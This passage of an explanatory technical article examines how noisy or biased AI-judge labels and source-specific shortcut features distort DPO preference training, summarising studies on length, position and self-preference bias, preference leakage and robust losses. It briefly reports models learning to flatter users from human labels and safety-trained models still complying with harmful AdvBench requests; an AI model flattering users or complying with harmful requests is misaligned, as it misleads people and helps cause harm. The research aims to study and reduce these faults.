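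If 20% of labels are flipped at random, A's win rate over B falls from 80% to 68%. The log-odds in favour of A, which DPO treats as a difference in reward, shrink from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. They stay positive, so A is still preferred, as it would be at any flip rate below 50%. Establishing this with the same confidence takes nearly four times as many labels. At β = 0.1, even the reduced log-odds correspond to multiplying A's probability relative to B's by about 1,900.

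Now take a judge whose labels match people's except that it adds 1.8 to the log-odds of whichever response is longer.

| Source of labels | A wins when it is longer | A wins when it is shorter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| People, with 20% random flips | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Judge that favours length | 96% | 40% | 68% |

Both sets of faulty labels favour A 68% of the time, so they cannot be distinguished by their average rate. But when A is the shorter response, the biased judge reverses the preference and favours A only about 40% of the time. Training on those labels with DPO at β = 0.1 lowers the probability of A relative to B by a factor of about 60. Collecting more labels from the same judge does not correct the error, because the recorded rate just gets closer to 40%.

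Real datasets rarely have many labels for the same pair, so random mistakes have to cancel out across similar pairs instead.

### How often AI judges agree with people

In recent tests, AI judges usually agree with people on 70 to 90% of items. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training models to talk with people who have dementia, compares an AI judge with three human annotators on 400 pairs. The judge's label matched the human majority 81.3% of the time. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 100 samples with three experts on each. GPT-5-Thinking matched the expert majority 75.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it 73.9% of the time.

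Raw agreement can be high by chance, especially if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's κ corrects for this and is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. GPT-5-Thinking had a κ of 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.27, a much wider gap than between their raw agreement percentages.

AI judges agree with people more often on narrow questions than on general quality. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge deciding whether a response broke a stated rule agreed with people 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), about as consistently as people agreed with each other. For general quality, Djuhera and colleagues cite human agreement of only 59 to 68% for UltraFeedback, and note that GPT-4 often gave both responses in a pair the same score.

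Ties also account for much of the disagreement between judges. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support, reports that pairs of AI judges gave the same verdict 66 to 76% of the time when they could call a tie. On items where neither judge called one, they agreed 82 to 91% of the time. A developer who drops near-ties therefore removes many of the least reliable labels, but also loses the pairs from which a model can learn fine distinctions.

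### Length and position

Length bias varies between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the tested models favoured longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked down responses padded with filler but rewarded complete ones, so they were not reacting to word count alone.

Reward models also differ. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test in which reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. Sometimes the correct solution is the short one and sometimes the long one. The researchers then applied a correction meant to remove the effect of length. The table gives the accuracy of three of the five models, before and after the correction:

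| Reward model | Correct solution is short | Correct solution is long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |

The two larger models were biased towards short solutions, and the correction restored most of the accuracy they had lost as a result. DeBERTa was biased towards long solutions. After the correction, its accuracy was slightly below chance in both cases, so its 83.7% seems to have come almost entirely from its length bias.

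Removing length bias can also remove part of the preference signal, since people sometimes do want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites tests of two corrections that weakened the link between reward and length. Both lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences, and both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. (The generators can also create differences in length before any judge sees the pair, which the next section covers.)

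Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the first or the second response it reads. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in model responses, estimates a separate term for it when measuring judges' preferences. The effect of position bias on DPO depends on how the developer orders the responses. Suppose a judge picks the first response automatically in 40% of cases and judges correctly in the rest. If the order is random, half of the automatic choices are wrong, so 20% of the labels are flipped at random, as in the earlier example. If the large model's response always comes first, every automatic choice favours the large model, and the error is systematic. Running the judge twice, with the order reversed, exposes the automatic choices because their verdicts change with the order.

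### A judge's preference for its own or related text

Many judges rate their own responses more highly than other judges do. Measuring this bias is difficult because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures bias as the amount by which a judge's scores for its own responses exceed "gold" judgments, which stand in for the responses' true quality.

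The size and even the direction of the bias depend on the judge:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses. Older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down. GPT and Claude judges also tended to favour other models from their own families.
- *UDA* (2025) compared judges on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, and found differences from −38% to +90% between a model's rating of its own answers and other judges' ratings of them.
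- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found much smaller effects when large judges rated smaller models from their own families. The Gemma judge raised its family's win rate by 3.8 percentage points and the Llama judge by 2.6, while the Qwen judge lowered its family's by 2.8.

Hiding the names of the models does little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own answer to a medical question with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges apparently respond to something in the text itself. One explanation, which *UDA* mentions, is that a model assigns a high probability to familiar styles of writing and then rates them highly.

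A judge's bias toward writing like its own matters most when the responses come from many models. If the judge's family wrote some of them, the judge labels those responses as chosen too often, and the trained model picks up that family's style. When the model in training writes both responses, the judge cannot favour one source over another, but it may still favour the response that reads more like its own writing.

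### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge can also overrate a model during evaluation if the model was trained on data from that judge or a closely related model. The trained model picks up features such as style and format from the data, and the judge scores them highly. This does not by itself put wrong labels in the training pairs, but it can hide label errors, because the evaluation has the same bias as the labels.

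In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three generators judge the students against one another. For each student they compared its win rate under its own generator with its average win rate under the two generators in the comparison. The preference leakage score is the relative excess, averaged over both students:

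excess = (win rate under own generator − average win rate) / average win rate

For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons under its own generator and 40% under the other has an average of 50% and an excess of 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the leakage score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair but −0.1% for the GPT-4o and Llama pair, so leakage was not universal. It was also weaker when the judge was less closely related to the generator. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the generators, and to 2.8% when they were older models from the same families.

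DPO produced much less leakage than supervised fine-tuning. For this test, Li and colleagues first trained the student on human-written answers, then sampled two responses per prompt and had GPT-4o or Gemini pick the better one. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 52.6% when the student's own labeller was the judge and 47.4% when the other model was. The labeller only chose between two existing responses, so its wording never entered the data. A developer who also uses the labeller to write the chosen responses would probably see more leakage.

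Judges could not reliably recognise their own students' responses, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82.4% of the time. Asking the judge to be fair did not help. The best remedy was to measure the judge's bias on separate examples and adjust its scores to correct for it. On pairs with human labels, this cut the bias in its errors from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Developers can also avoid much of the problem by using an evaluator from a different model family than the labeller.

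### Human labels are noisy too

These faults would matter less if human labels were no better, and on some tasks people often disagree. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. Pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time, while an AI judge matched the human majority 72% of the time.

That comparison favours the judge, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. If each person has an 80% chance of picking A, two people agree only 68% of the time. A judge that always picks A agrees with one person 80% of the time and with a majority of three 90% of the time. *STATe-of-Thoughts* therefore includes a fairer test, which removes one person from the group and compares both that person and the judge with the rest. In 84.1% of these comparisons, the judge agreed with the others at least as often as the removed person did.

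Human annotators also have systematic biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that they favour longer responses, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference. Human labels can therefore teach a model to flatter its users. If the developer wants true answers, a judge with a reliable reference answer may give better labels than a person would.

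An AI label is also better than a human one for matching the majority view when individuals often disagree and the budget allows only one label per pair. This holds only if the judge's mistakes do not follow a trait such as length. If they do, people have an advantage that grows with the number of labels. In the earlier example, a majority of five people picks A 94% of the time. When A is shorter, a majority of five answers from the length-biased judge picks it only 32% of the time, down from 40% for a single answer.

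### Panels and second scorers

Using several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time reach about 90% by majority vote if their mistakes are independent, but gain nothing if their mistakes are identical. *LLMAdBench* found that pooling the votes of eight AI judges still gave worse results than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a majority vote of three judges matched the experts 69.2% of the time, less often than GPT-5-Thinking did alone.

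A second scorer can instead be used to filter the data by discarding pairs on which the two scorers disagree. If each scorer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, and keeping only those would cut the error rate from 20% to about 6%. But if both scorers favour longer responses, the pairs mislabelled because of length are the most likely to be kept.

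Djuhera and colleagues tested this kind of filter on five open datasets, with their independent reward model as the second scorer. The table gives the average score on 14 benchmarks for two models trained with DPO, before and after filtering:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3's pairs | 53.96 → 54.94 | 59.56 → 60.48 |
| ORPO | 52.09 → 52.96 | 58.52 → 59.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 → 52.85 | 58.39 → 59.04 |
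| HelpSteer | 50.44 → 51.36 | 57.02 → 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 → 50.62 | 58.11 → 58.82 |

The average rose in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though the filtered datasets were smaller. This is good evidence that many of the removed pairs were harmful or at least useless. Some may have been near-ties rather than label errors. Benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code are also weak evidence of whether people prefer the new model's answers.

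The filter did less well when Djuhera and colleagues used it to build a new mixture from all five datasets. With this filter alone, the Llama model scored 51.74, below the 53.96 it reached on Tülu 3's pairs. A mixture selected for good prompts and task balance, without the filter, scored 52.86. The full recipe combined all of these steps and reached 56.04, so removing reversed pairs helped but did not make up for a poor choice of prompts.

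### Losses built for noisy labels

Another approach keeps every pair and changes the loss so that doubtful labels have less influence. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, introduce a version of this called DPO-PRO. It needs an estimate q of the probability that A is preferred to B, which a developer can get by asking a judge the same question several times. The loss then assumes that the true probability lies somewhere near q and uses the least favourable value in that range:

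- if the model currently favours A, the loss uses q − √(ρq(1−q)), or 0 if this is negative
- if the model currently favours B, it uses q + √(ρq(1−q)), or 1 if this is greater than 1

ρ sets the width of the range. At ρ = 0.1, a model that favours A trains towards 0.67 instead of 0.80 when q is 0.80, but towards 0.96 when q is 0.99. The loss therefore lowers the model's target most when the judge is unsure. When q is 0 or 1, as it is with a single label per pair, DPO-PRO is the same as DPO unless the developer first softens the labels.

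DPO-PRO offers limited protection against systematic error. In the length example, the judge picks the shorter A 40% of the time, so q is 0.40 and the range runs from about 0.25 to 0.55. Because the range includes 0.5, the loss is lowest when training leaves the relative probability of A and B unchanged. DPO-PRO keeps the model from learning the wrong preference here but cannot recover the right one. If the judge picked B 90% of the time, the whole range would lie below 0.5 and the model would still learn to favour B.

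Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback by flipping labels at random. The table gives the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the dataset's chosen one. DrDPO is an earlier robust loss.

| Share of labels flipped | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
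| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level on this measure, but their figures show both DPO and DrDPO ahead at 30% noise. DPO-PRO has its clearest advantage at 60% noise, where labels are wrong more often than right. At that level, an 80% preference for A is recorded as 44%, so a loss that makes the model learn less from such labels does less harm.

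On a second task, models wrote rules for deciding which women in a maternal health programme should get a phone call from a health worker. With no flipped labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% flipped, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. Nothing in the method explains why DPO-PRO should do so much better with corrupted labels than with clean ones, so the results may vary a great deal between runs. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the final comparisons. Based on these experiments, developers have little reason to replace DPO unless they expect very noisy labels.

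### Correcting synthetic labels with a human-labelled sample

A small set of human labels can correct a systematic error because it shows which way the judge leans. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, apply this idea to models that generate images. Their loss has two parts:

loss = average loss on all pairs, using synthetic labels + average over human-labelled pairs of (loss with the human label − loss with the synthetic label)

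In the length example, the judge picks the shorter A 40% of the time, while people pick it 80% of the time. The first part of the loss reflects the judge's 40%. The second part measures the 40-point difference on the human-labelled pairs and adds it back, which gives 80%. The correction works on average whatever the judge's bias, as long as the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs. It becomes less precise as that sample shrinks. If people label a quarter of the pairs, each correction counts four times, and so does each annotator's mistake.

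Pham and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of images and kept the human labels on 1,250 of them. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text, labelled the rest and agreed with people on about 80% of a separate sample. The researchers trained two versions of the image model Stable Diffusion, SD1.5 and SDXL, on pairs from two datasets. The results below are PickScores, an automatic estimate of human preference:

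| Dataset and model | 1,250 human labels, DPO | With 3,750 synthetic labels, DPO | With 3,750 synthetic labels, DeDPO | 5,000 human labels, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA-5K, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA-5K, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

Plain DPO improved little with the synthetic labels and got worse in one case. DeDPO improved on the human-only baseline in all four cases and roughly matched training on 5,000 human labels. But the differences are small, and on HPDv2 even the additional human labels had little effect.

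With about 1,200 human labels and SD1.5, plain DPO's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 synthetic pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, while DeDPO's stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. Plain DPO's decline is expected if the synthetic labels have a systematic error, because a larger share of biased labels outweighs the human ones.

Pham and colleagues also tried labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time. On FiFA-5K with SD1.5, plain DPO fell to 21.46 with these labels, while DeDPO scored 21.90, almost the same as with the much better Qwen labels. The DeDPO score is hard to explain, because labels no better than a coin flip should have left it close to the human-only score of 21.76. With SDXL, DeDPO did match the human-only baseline, at 22.57. Some of the improvement with SD1.5 may therefore come from a side effect of the loss rather than from information in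 the synthetic labels.

The correction does not depend on images, since DPO for text also treats each pair as a choice between two outcomes. These experiments do not establish whether the correction works as well for language models.

### Choosing which pairs people label

Pham and colleagues picked the pairs for human labelling at random. A developer could instead send people only the pairs on which the judge is most likely to be wrong. Suppose a judge labels 100 pairs, 70 with high confidence and 30 with low confidence. If it is right on 90% of the first group and 57% of the second, it makes about 20 mistakes. If people label those 30 low-confidence pairs instead and are right 80% of the time, the total falls to about 13.

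The saving depends on how well the judge's confidence predicts its accuracy. *STATe-of-Thoughts* found only a weak relationship when it sorted pairs of arguments by the gap between the judge's scores. The judge matched the human majority on 70.6% of the pairs with a small gap and 75.0% of those with a large one. Sending people only the close pairs would therefore have missed most of the judge's disagreements with the human majority. People also agreed with each other on only 58% of the close pairs, so a single human label would often not have settled which argument people preferred.

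It may be better to ask a person when judges from different model families disagree, or when a verdict changes after the responses swap places. Neither check will catch a bias that all the judges share, because they will agree on the wrong answer. A developer can guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree. If the judges are wrong much more often when the better response is short, for example, the sample will show it, and the developer can use the human labels to correct the rest of the dataset. The correction must give less weight to pairs that were more likely to be selected for human labelling, or the difficult pairs will count for too much.

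## When chosen and rejected responses differ in the wrong way

A correctly labeled preference pair can still reinforce the wrong trait. In the radiator example, the large model's answer was correct, but DPO could reinforce its list layout as well as its correctness. If many pairs in a dataset differ this way, layout becomes a shortcut feature, a trait that separates chosen from rejected responses but isn't what people prefer.

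### How bullets can outweigh correctness

Suppose one source writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. The chosen source uses bullets 80% of the time and is correct 70% of the time. The rejected source uses bullets 20% of the time and is correct 60% of the time. Within each source, bullets and correctness are independent. By Pan and colleagues' theorem, DPO at β = 1 multiplies the probability of each kind of response by π_w/π_l, before rescaling:

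| Kind of response | Share of chosen (π_w) | Share of rejected (π_l) | π_w/π_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted, correct | 0.56 | 0.12 | 4.67 |
| Bulleted, wrong | 0.24 | 0.08 | 3.00 |
| Plain, correct | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Plain, wrong | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The odds of a bulleted response rise by a factor of 16, while the odds of a correct one rise by a factor of only 1.56. The odds of a bulleted wrong answer relative to a plain correct one therefore rise by a factor of about 10.

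The model still becomes more accurate in this idealised setting. If it starts with bullets in 50% of its responses and correct answers in 65%, it ends with 94% and 74%. Actual training may do worse, because a pair loses influence as its margin grows. In 64% of these pairs, only the chosen response has bullets. Once the model strongly favours bullets, these pairs have little effect, even if the model has learned nothing about the answer. It can still learn correctness from the 32% of pairs in which both responses have bullets or neither does. There would be no such pairs if the chosen source always used bullets and the rejected source never did.

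Removing label errors does not solve this problem. In 18% of the pairs, the chosen answer is wrong and the rejected one is correct. A perfect filter would remove those pairs and strengthen the signal for correctness, but the factor of 16 for bullets would stay the same.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how often a single trait predicts the label when two fixed models write the two sides:

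accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |p_c − p_r|

Here p_c and p_r are the rates at which the chosen and rejected models show the trait. In the example, bullets predict the label 80% of the time and correctness 55%. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change either figure.

A trait can also predict which response is chosen even when its average is the same across chosen and rejected responses. If chosen responses use more bullets than rejected ones for mathematics problems but fewer for letters, the two differences may cancel. The trained model can still learn a separate shortcut for each task because it can distinguish a mathematics problem from a letter.

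### Safety training with responses from stronger models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how the source of the responses affects safety. They used six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first applied supervised fine-tuning to each model, using 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built preference pairs in several ways and trained each model with DPO at β = 0.1.

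In three of the schemes, the rejected response came from the model being trained, and the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the chosen side of an existing dataset. In three other schemes, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool generated by the model being trained alone, by all six small models, or by those six plus GPT-4o and four larger models. The baseline was each dataset's original pairs, which had been labelled by GPT-4 for the general data and by people for the safety data.

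With 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, the schemes' average scores over five general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 0.02 of each other for every model. But for Mistral 7B v0.3, larger differences on individual benchmarks offset each other. It scored higher on TruthfulQA with GPT-4o's responses as chosen than with UltraFeedback's original pairs (0.50 compared with 0.39), but lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (0.37 compared with 0.47).

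For safety, Wang and colleagues used 10,000 prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset and tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rates, where lower is safer:

| Source of pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
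|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen response over own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-4o's response over own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% |
| Larger model's response over own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% |
| Six small models, ranked | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% |
| All eleven models, ranked | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| Human-labelled pairs | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
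| Own responses, ranked | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% |

For all six models, pairs made entirely from the model's own responses gave the lowest rate, and the schemes that paired a chosen response from another source with a rejected response from the model gave the three highest. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with prompts from a second safety dataset, HH-RLHF.

Synthetic text alone cannot explain these results, since the safest models learned only from text they had written themselves. When the chosen and rejected responses both came from the dataset, the attack success rate averaged 26% across the six models. It rose to 57% when Wang and colleagues kept the dataset's chosen responses but replaced the rejected ones with the trained model's own. The quality of the chosen responses therefore does not explain the difference. The more likely cause is that the chosen and rejected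 responses came from different sources.

Label errors are another possible cause. In the three worst schemes, neither a person nor a reward model compared the two responses. The models already had some safety training, so they may have refused some harmful requests that the other source answered. Such a pair would train the model not to refuse. Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which a reward model also ranks the pairs that mix GPT-4o's responses with the model's own. This variant could help separate the two explanations, but their full table of attack success rates does not include it.

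Mixing many models did much less harm when a reward model assigned the labels. The pool of eleven models gave an average attack success rate of 22%, slightly better than the human-labelled pairs. On a second measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a stock refusal phrase, this pool had the lowest rate for five of the six models tested and tied with the model's own responses for the sixth. The advantage of wholly self-generated pairs over a large ranked pool therefore depends on the measure. With only 100 test prompts, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

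### Separability and the speed of learning

The training loss supports the idea that the models learned a shortcut. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, but fell slowly when both responses came from the model being trained. The models trained on GPT-4o's responses still complied with many harmful requests, so they had learned something from the pairs other than reliable refusal.

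Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. A linear classifier adds up weighted features of a response and classifies it by the total, so it can succeed only if the difference between the groups is fairly simple. When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, nearly all of them scored close to 1 and nearly all rejected responses scored close to 0. With the model's own ranked responses, the scores of the two groups overlapped.

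Across all models and datasets, the attack success rate was lowest when the classifier could separate the responses moderately well. Wang and colleagues argue that very easy separation lets a model rely on superficial cues, while very poor separation means the preference signal is weak or inconsistent.

A dataset can be highly separable without containing a shortcut. For example, a linear classifier could separate clear refusals from harmful answers, which is the difference a developer wants the model to learn. Separability is a warning sign when the loss falls quickly but the intended behaviour does not improve.

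### Why matching length and format did not help

Wang and colleagues tried to find the shortcut by removing likely candidates from the pairs that combined the dataset's chosen responses with the model's own. Before they removed anything, the attack success rate was 51%, which matches the result for Llama 2 7B.

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length for chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
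| Speaker labels, list symbols and other stray formatting removed | 60% |
| Only pairs with equal scores for relevance to the prompt | 53% |

None of the changes made the model clearly safer. With only 100 prompts, even the 9-point rise after cleaning the format could be partly due to chance. The experiments make it unlikely that any one of these traits was the whole shortcut, but they do not identify the shortcut. Each experiment also changed only one trait, so the model could have relied on another instead.

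Matching the average length also leaves differences within individual pairs and types of prompt. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes an analysis by Moya and colleagues that distinguishes two ways DPO can learn an irrelevant trait. The trait may be more common in chosen responses, so DPO starts learning it from the first training step. It may also be correlated with content that people prefer, so DPO attributes part of the preference for that content to the trait. Balancing the trait's average across the dataset addresses only the first problem.

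Wording can reveal the source of a response even when differences in length and layout are removed. *Style over Substance* (2026), a study of how models judge descriptions of emotion, trained a classifier on word frequencies to identify which of several systems had written a description. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The researchers then tried to predict which of two descriptions people preferred without using the content. A predictor given only the source systems scored 65.5, close to the 66.5 of a judge trained on the text. A predictor given only the lengths scored 56.1. One given both source and length scored 65.8, and 64.4 on pairs matched for length. The study did not involve DPO training, but it shows that controlling for length may remove little of the source's influence when different sources write the two responses.

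*Style-Debiased DPO* proposes finding pairs that state the same fact in different styles and treating them as ties. A tie trains the model to prefer neither style, whatever the difference between them, so the method does not require a list of every irrelevant trait. It depends on recognising when two responses agree on the facts, which is much harder for advice or creative writing than for a factual question.

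### Mismatched sources outside safety

Wang and colleagues describe the harm as specific to safety, but other experiments found it in general tasks too. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained Llama 2 7B on pairs for 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. When one model wrote both responses, they sampled five and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. When two models wrote them, they sampled one from each. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks, both judged by GPT-4o-mini:

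| Source of pairs | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.43% | 8.90% |
| Own responses | 16.81% | 16.67% |
| Gemma 2 9B only | 13.12% | 11.57% |
| Mistral 7B only | 12.07% | 10.42% |
| Gemma and Mistral, labelled by the reward model | 11.51% | 10.55% |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 8.99% | 6.68% |

The last two rows use the same responses and differ only in the labels. When Gemma's response was always chosen, the model ended up worse than it started. It also used more emojis, bold text and bullets, all of which were more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's.

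The reward model chose Gemma's response in about 70% of pairs, which also weakens any shortcut based on Gemma's style. Suppose Gemma used bullets in 80% of its responses and Mistral in 20%, and bullets did not affect the reward model's choices. If Gemma's response is always chosen, pairs in which only the chosen response has bullets outnumber pairs in which only the rejected response has them by 16 to 1. If Gemma's response is chosen 70% of the time, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1. The reward model's labels may also have been more accurate, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from weakening the shortcut.

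Human-written responses can cause the same trouble. In another test, Huang and Goyal used human solutions to school mathematics problems as the chosen responses and Llama 2's own attempts as the rejected ones. After DPO, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, fell from 23.88% to 18.20%. The model repeated itself, wrote nonsensical calculations, and used more digits, which were more common in the human solutions than in its own attempts.

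Huang and Goyal propose selecting pairs with a large difference in quality and few other differences. Their measure is

DCRM = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability gap + 1)

The reward gap is the difference between the scores a reward model gives the two responses. The edit distance is the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the log-probability gap is the difference between the log-probabilities the reference model assigns to them. For the mixed Gemma and Mistral pairs, sampling more responses and choosing the pair with the highest DCRM raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 14.13% to 16.82%. Choosing by reward gap alone gave 16.20%, so most of the gain came from sampling more responses and choosing pairs with larger reward gaps.

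Curci and colleagues tested fixed sources on a wider set of tasks. They started with a dataset in which several models had answered each prompt and an AI judge had ranked the answers. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of a larger and a smaller model from the same family, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. They repeated this with five different pairs of models. They also built a version from nine models without a judge, using benchmark scores to decide which model's response to choose. The table gives the average change in score over seven benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following:

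| Trained model | Many models, ranked by a judge | One fixed pair (average of five) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

With nine models, no single trait separates chosen from rejected responses as consistently as with a fixed pair. Three of the four trained models improved, but they recovered only 16% to 39% of the gap between a fixed pair and the judged dataset. The rest may be due to better labels from the judge or better responses in the original dataset.

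Length may have been the shortcut in some of these datasets. Gemma 2 27B's chosen responses were longer than the 9B model's rejected ones 87% of the time. But OLMo 2 7B's chosen responses were longer than the 1B model's only 48% of the time, and training on those pairs also gave poor results. On school mathematics problems, a classifier given only 11 formatting traits, such as bold text and answer markers, still ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for an OLMo 2 pair, and 100% of the time for another pair of models. Curci and colleagues did not remove these traits and retrain, so their evidence that the traits caused the poor results is indirect.

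Other experiments have succeeded with mismatched sources. Geng and colleagues matched Tülu 3's average score using a single pair of Qwen 2.5 models. Cai and colleagues got better results by pairing GPT-4o's verified programs with smaller models' failures than with the trained model's own failures. A mismatch is therefore risky but doesn't always cause failure. It may matter less when the chosen response is reliably better, such as when a program has passed its tests, or when the chosen source's other traits are useful.

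### Building pairs around one criterion

Many of these methods collect responses first and then look for a useful difference between them. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (CAPS) starts with the difference the developer wants to teach. The developer supplies a criterion, such as citing primary sources, and a model writes prompts where that criterion might matter. Several models then write a total of 20 responses to each prompt.

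An AI judge scores every response from 1 to 10 on how well it meets the criterion. The same model also scores overall quality, using a separate instruction that does not mention the criterion. CAPS uses these scores in two tests.

The Empirical Activation Test checks whether the criterion matters for a prompt. It sorts responses into those that score above 7 on the criterion and those that score below 7. It then compares their overall quality:

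d = (average quality when the criterion is met − average quality when it is not) / typical spread of quality within the groups

CAPS keeps the prompt if d is between 0.5 and 2. If the averages are 8.0 and 7.2 and the spread is 1, d is 0.8 and the prompt stays. With the criterion about primary sources, a request for a poem would probably fall below the lower limit, because citations would not improve the poem. The upper limit removes prompts for which the difference is too obvious, such as when one answer is in the wrong language.

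The Attribution Ratio checks individual pairs. It compares the difference in the criterion scores, Δ_A, with the difference in overall quality, Δ_B:

AR = Δ_A / max(Δ_A, Δ_B)

CAPS requires each pair to have a ratio of at least 0.6. If the chosen response is 2 points better on the criterion but 4 points better overall, the ratio is 0.5 and CAPS drops the pair, because much of the improvement seems to come from something else. In one medical pair that CAPS kept, the chosen response named the correct drug and the rejected one named a drug with the side effect the patient wanted to avoid. They differed by 8 points on the criterion and 2 points overall, for a ratio of 1. CAPS also requires the chosen response to score at least 6 for overall quality and to beat the rejected one by 1 to 5 points.

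The ratio can detect an irrelevant trait only if that trait affects the judge's quality score. If every chosen response used bullets and they didn't affect the judge's score, every pair could have a ratio of 1 and DPO could still train the model to use bullets. In one of the published examples, the criterion is to give varied ways to say "thank you for your help", and the chosen response lists about twice as many phrases as the rejected one. The pair has a ratio of 1, but training on it could teach the model to write longer lists.

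CAPS nevertheless did well against human-labelled data. The table compares 20,000 CAPS pairs with 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3:

| Model and training data | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no DPO | 82.26 | 25.67 | 57.00 | 59.00 |
| Qwen3 8B, HelpSteer3 | 84.47 | 32.33 | 66.51 | 58.96 |
| Qwen3 8B, CAPS | 86.32 | 35.00 | 68.59 | 74.53 |
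| Qwen3 14B, no DPO | 85.40 | 27.67 | 63.23 | 70.42 |
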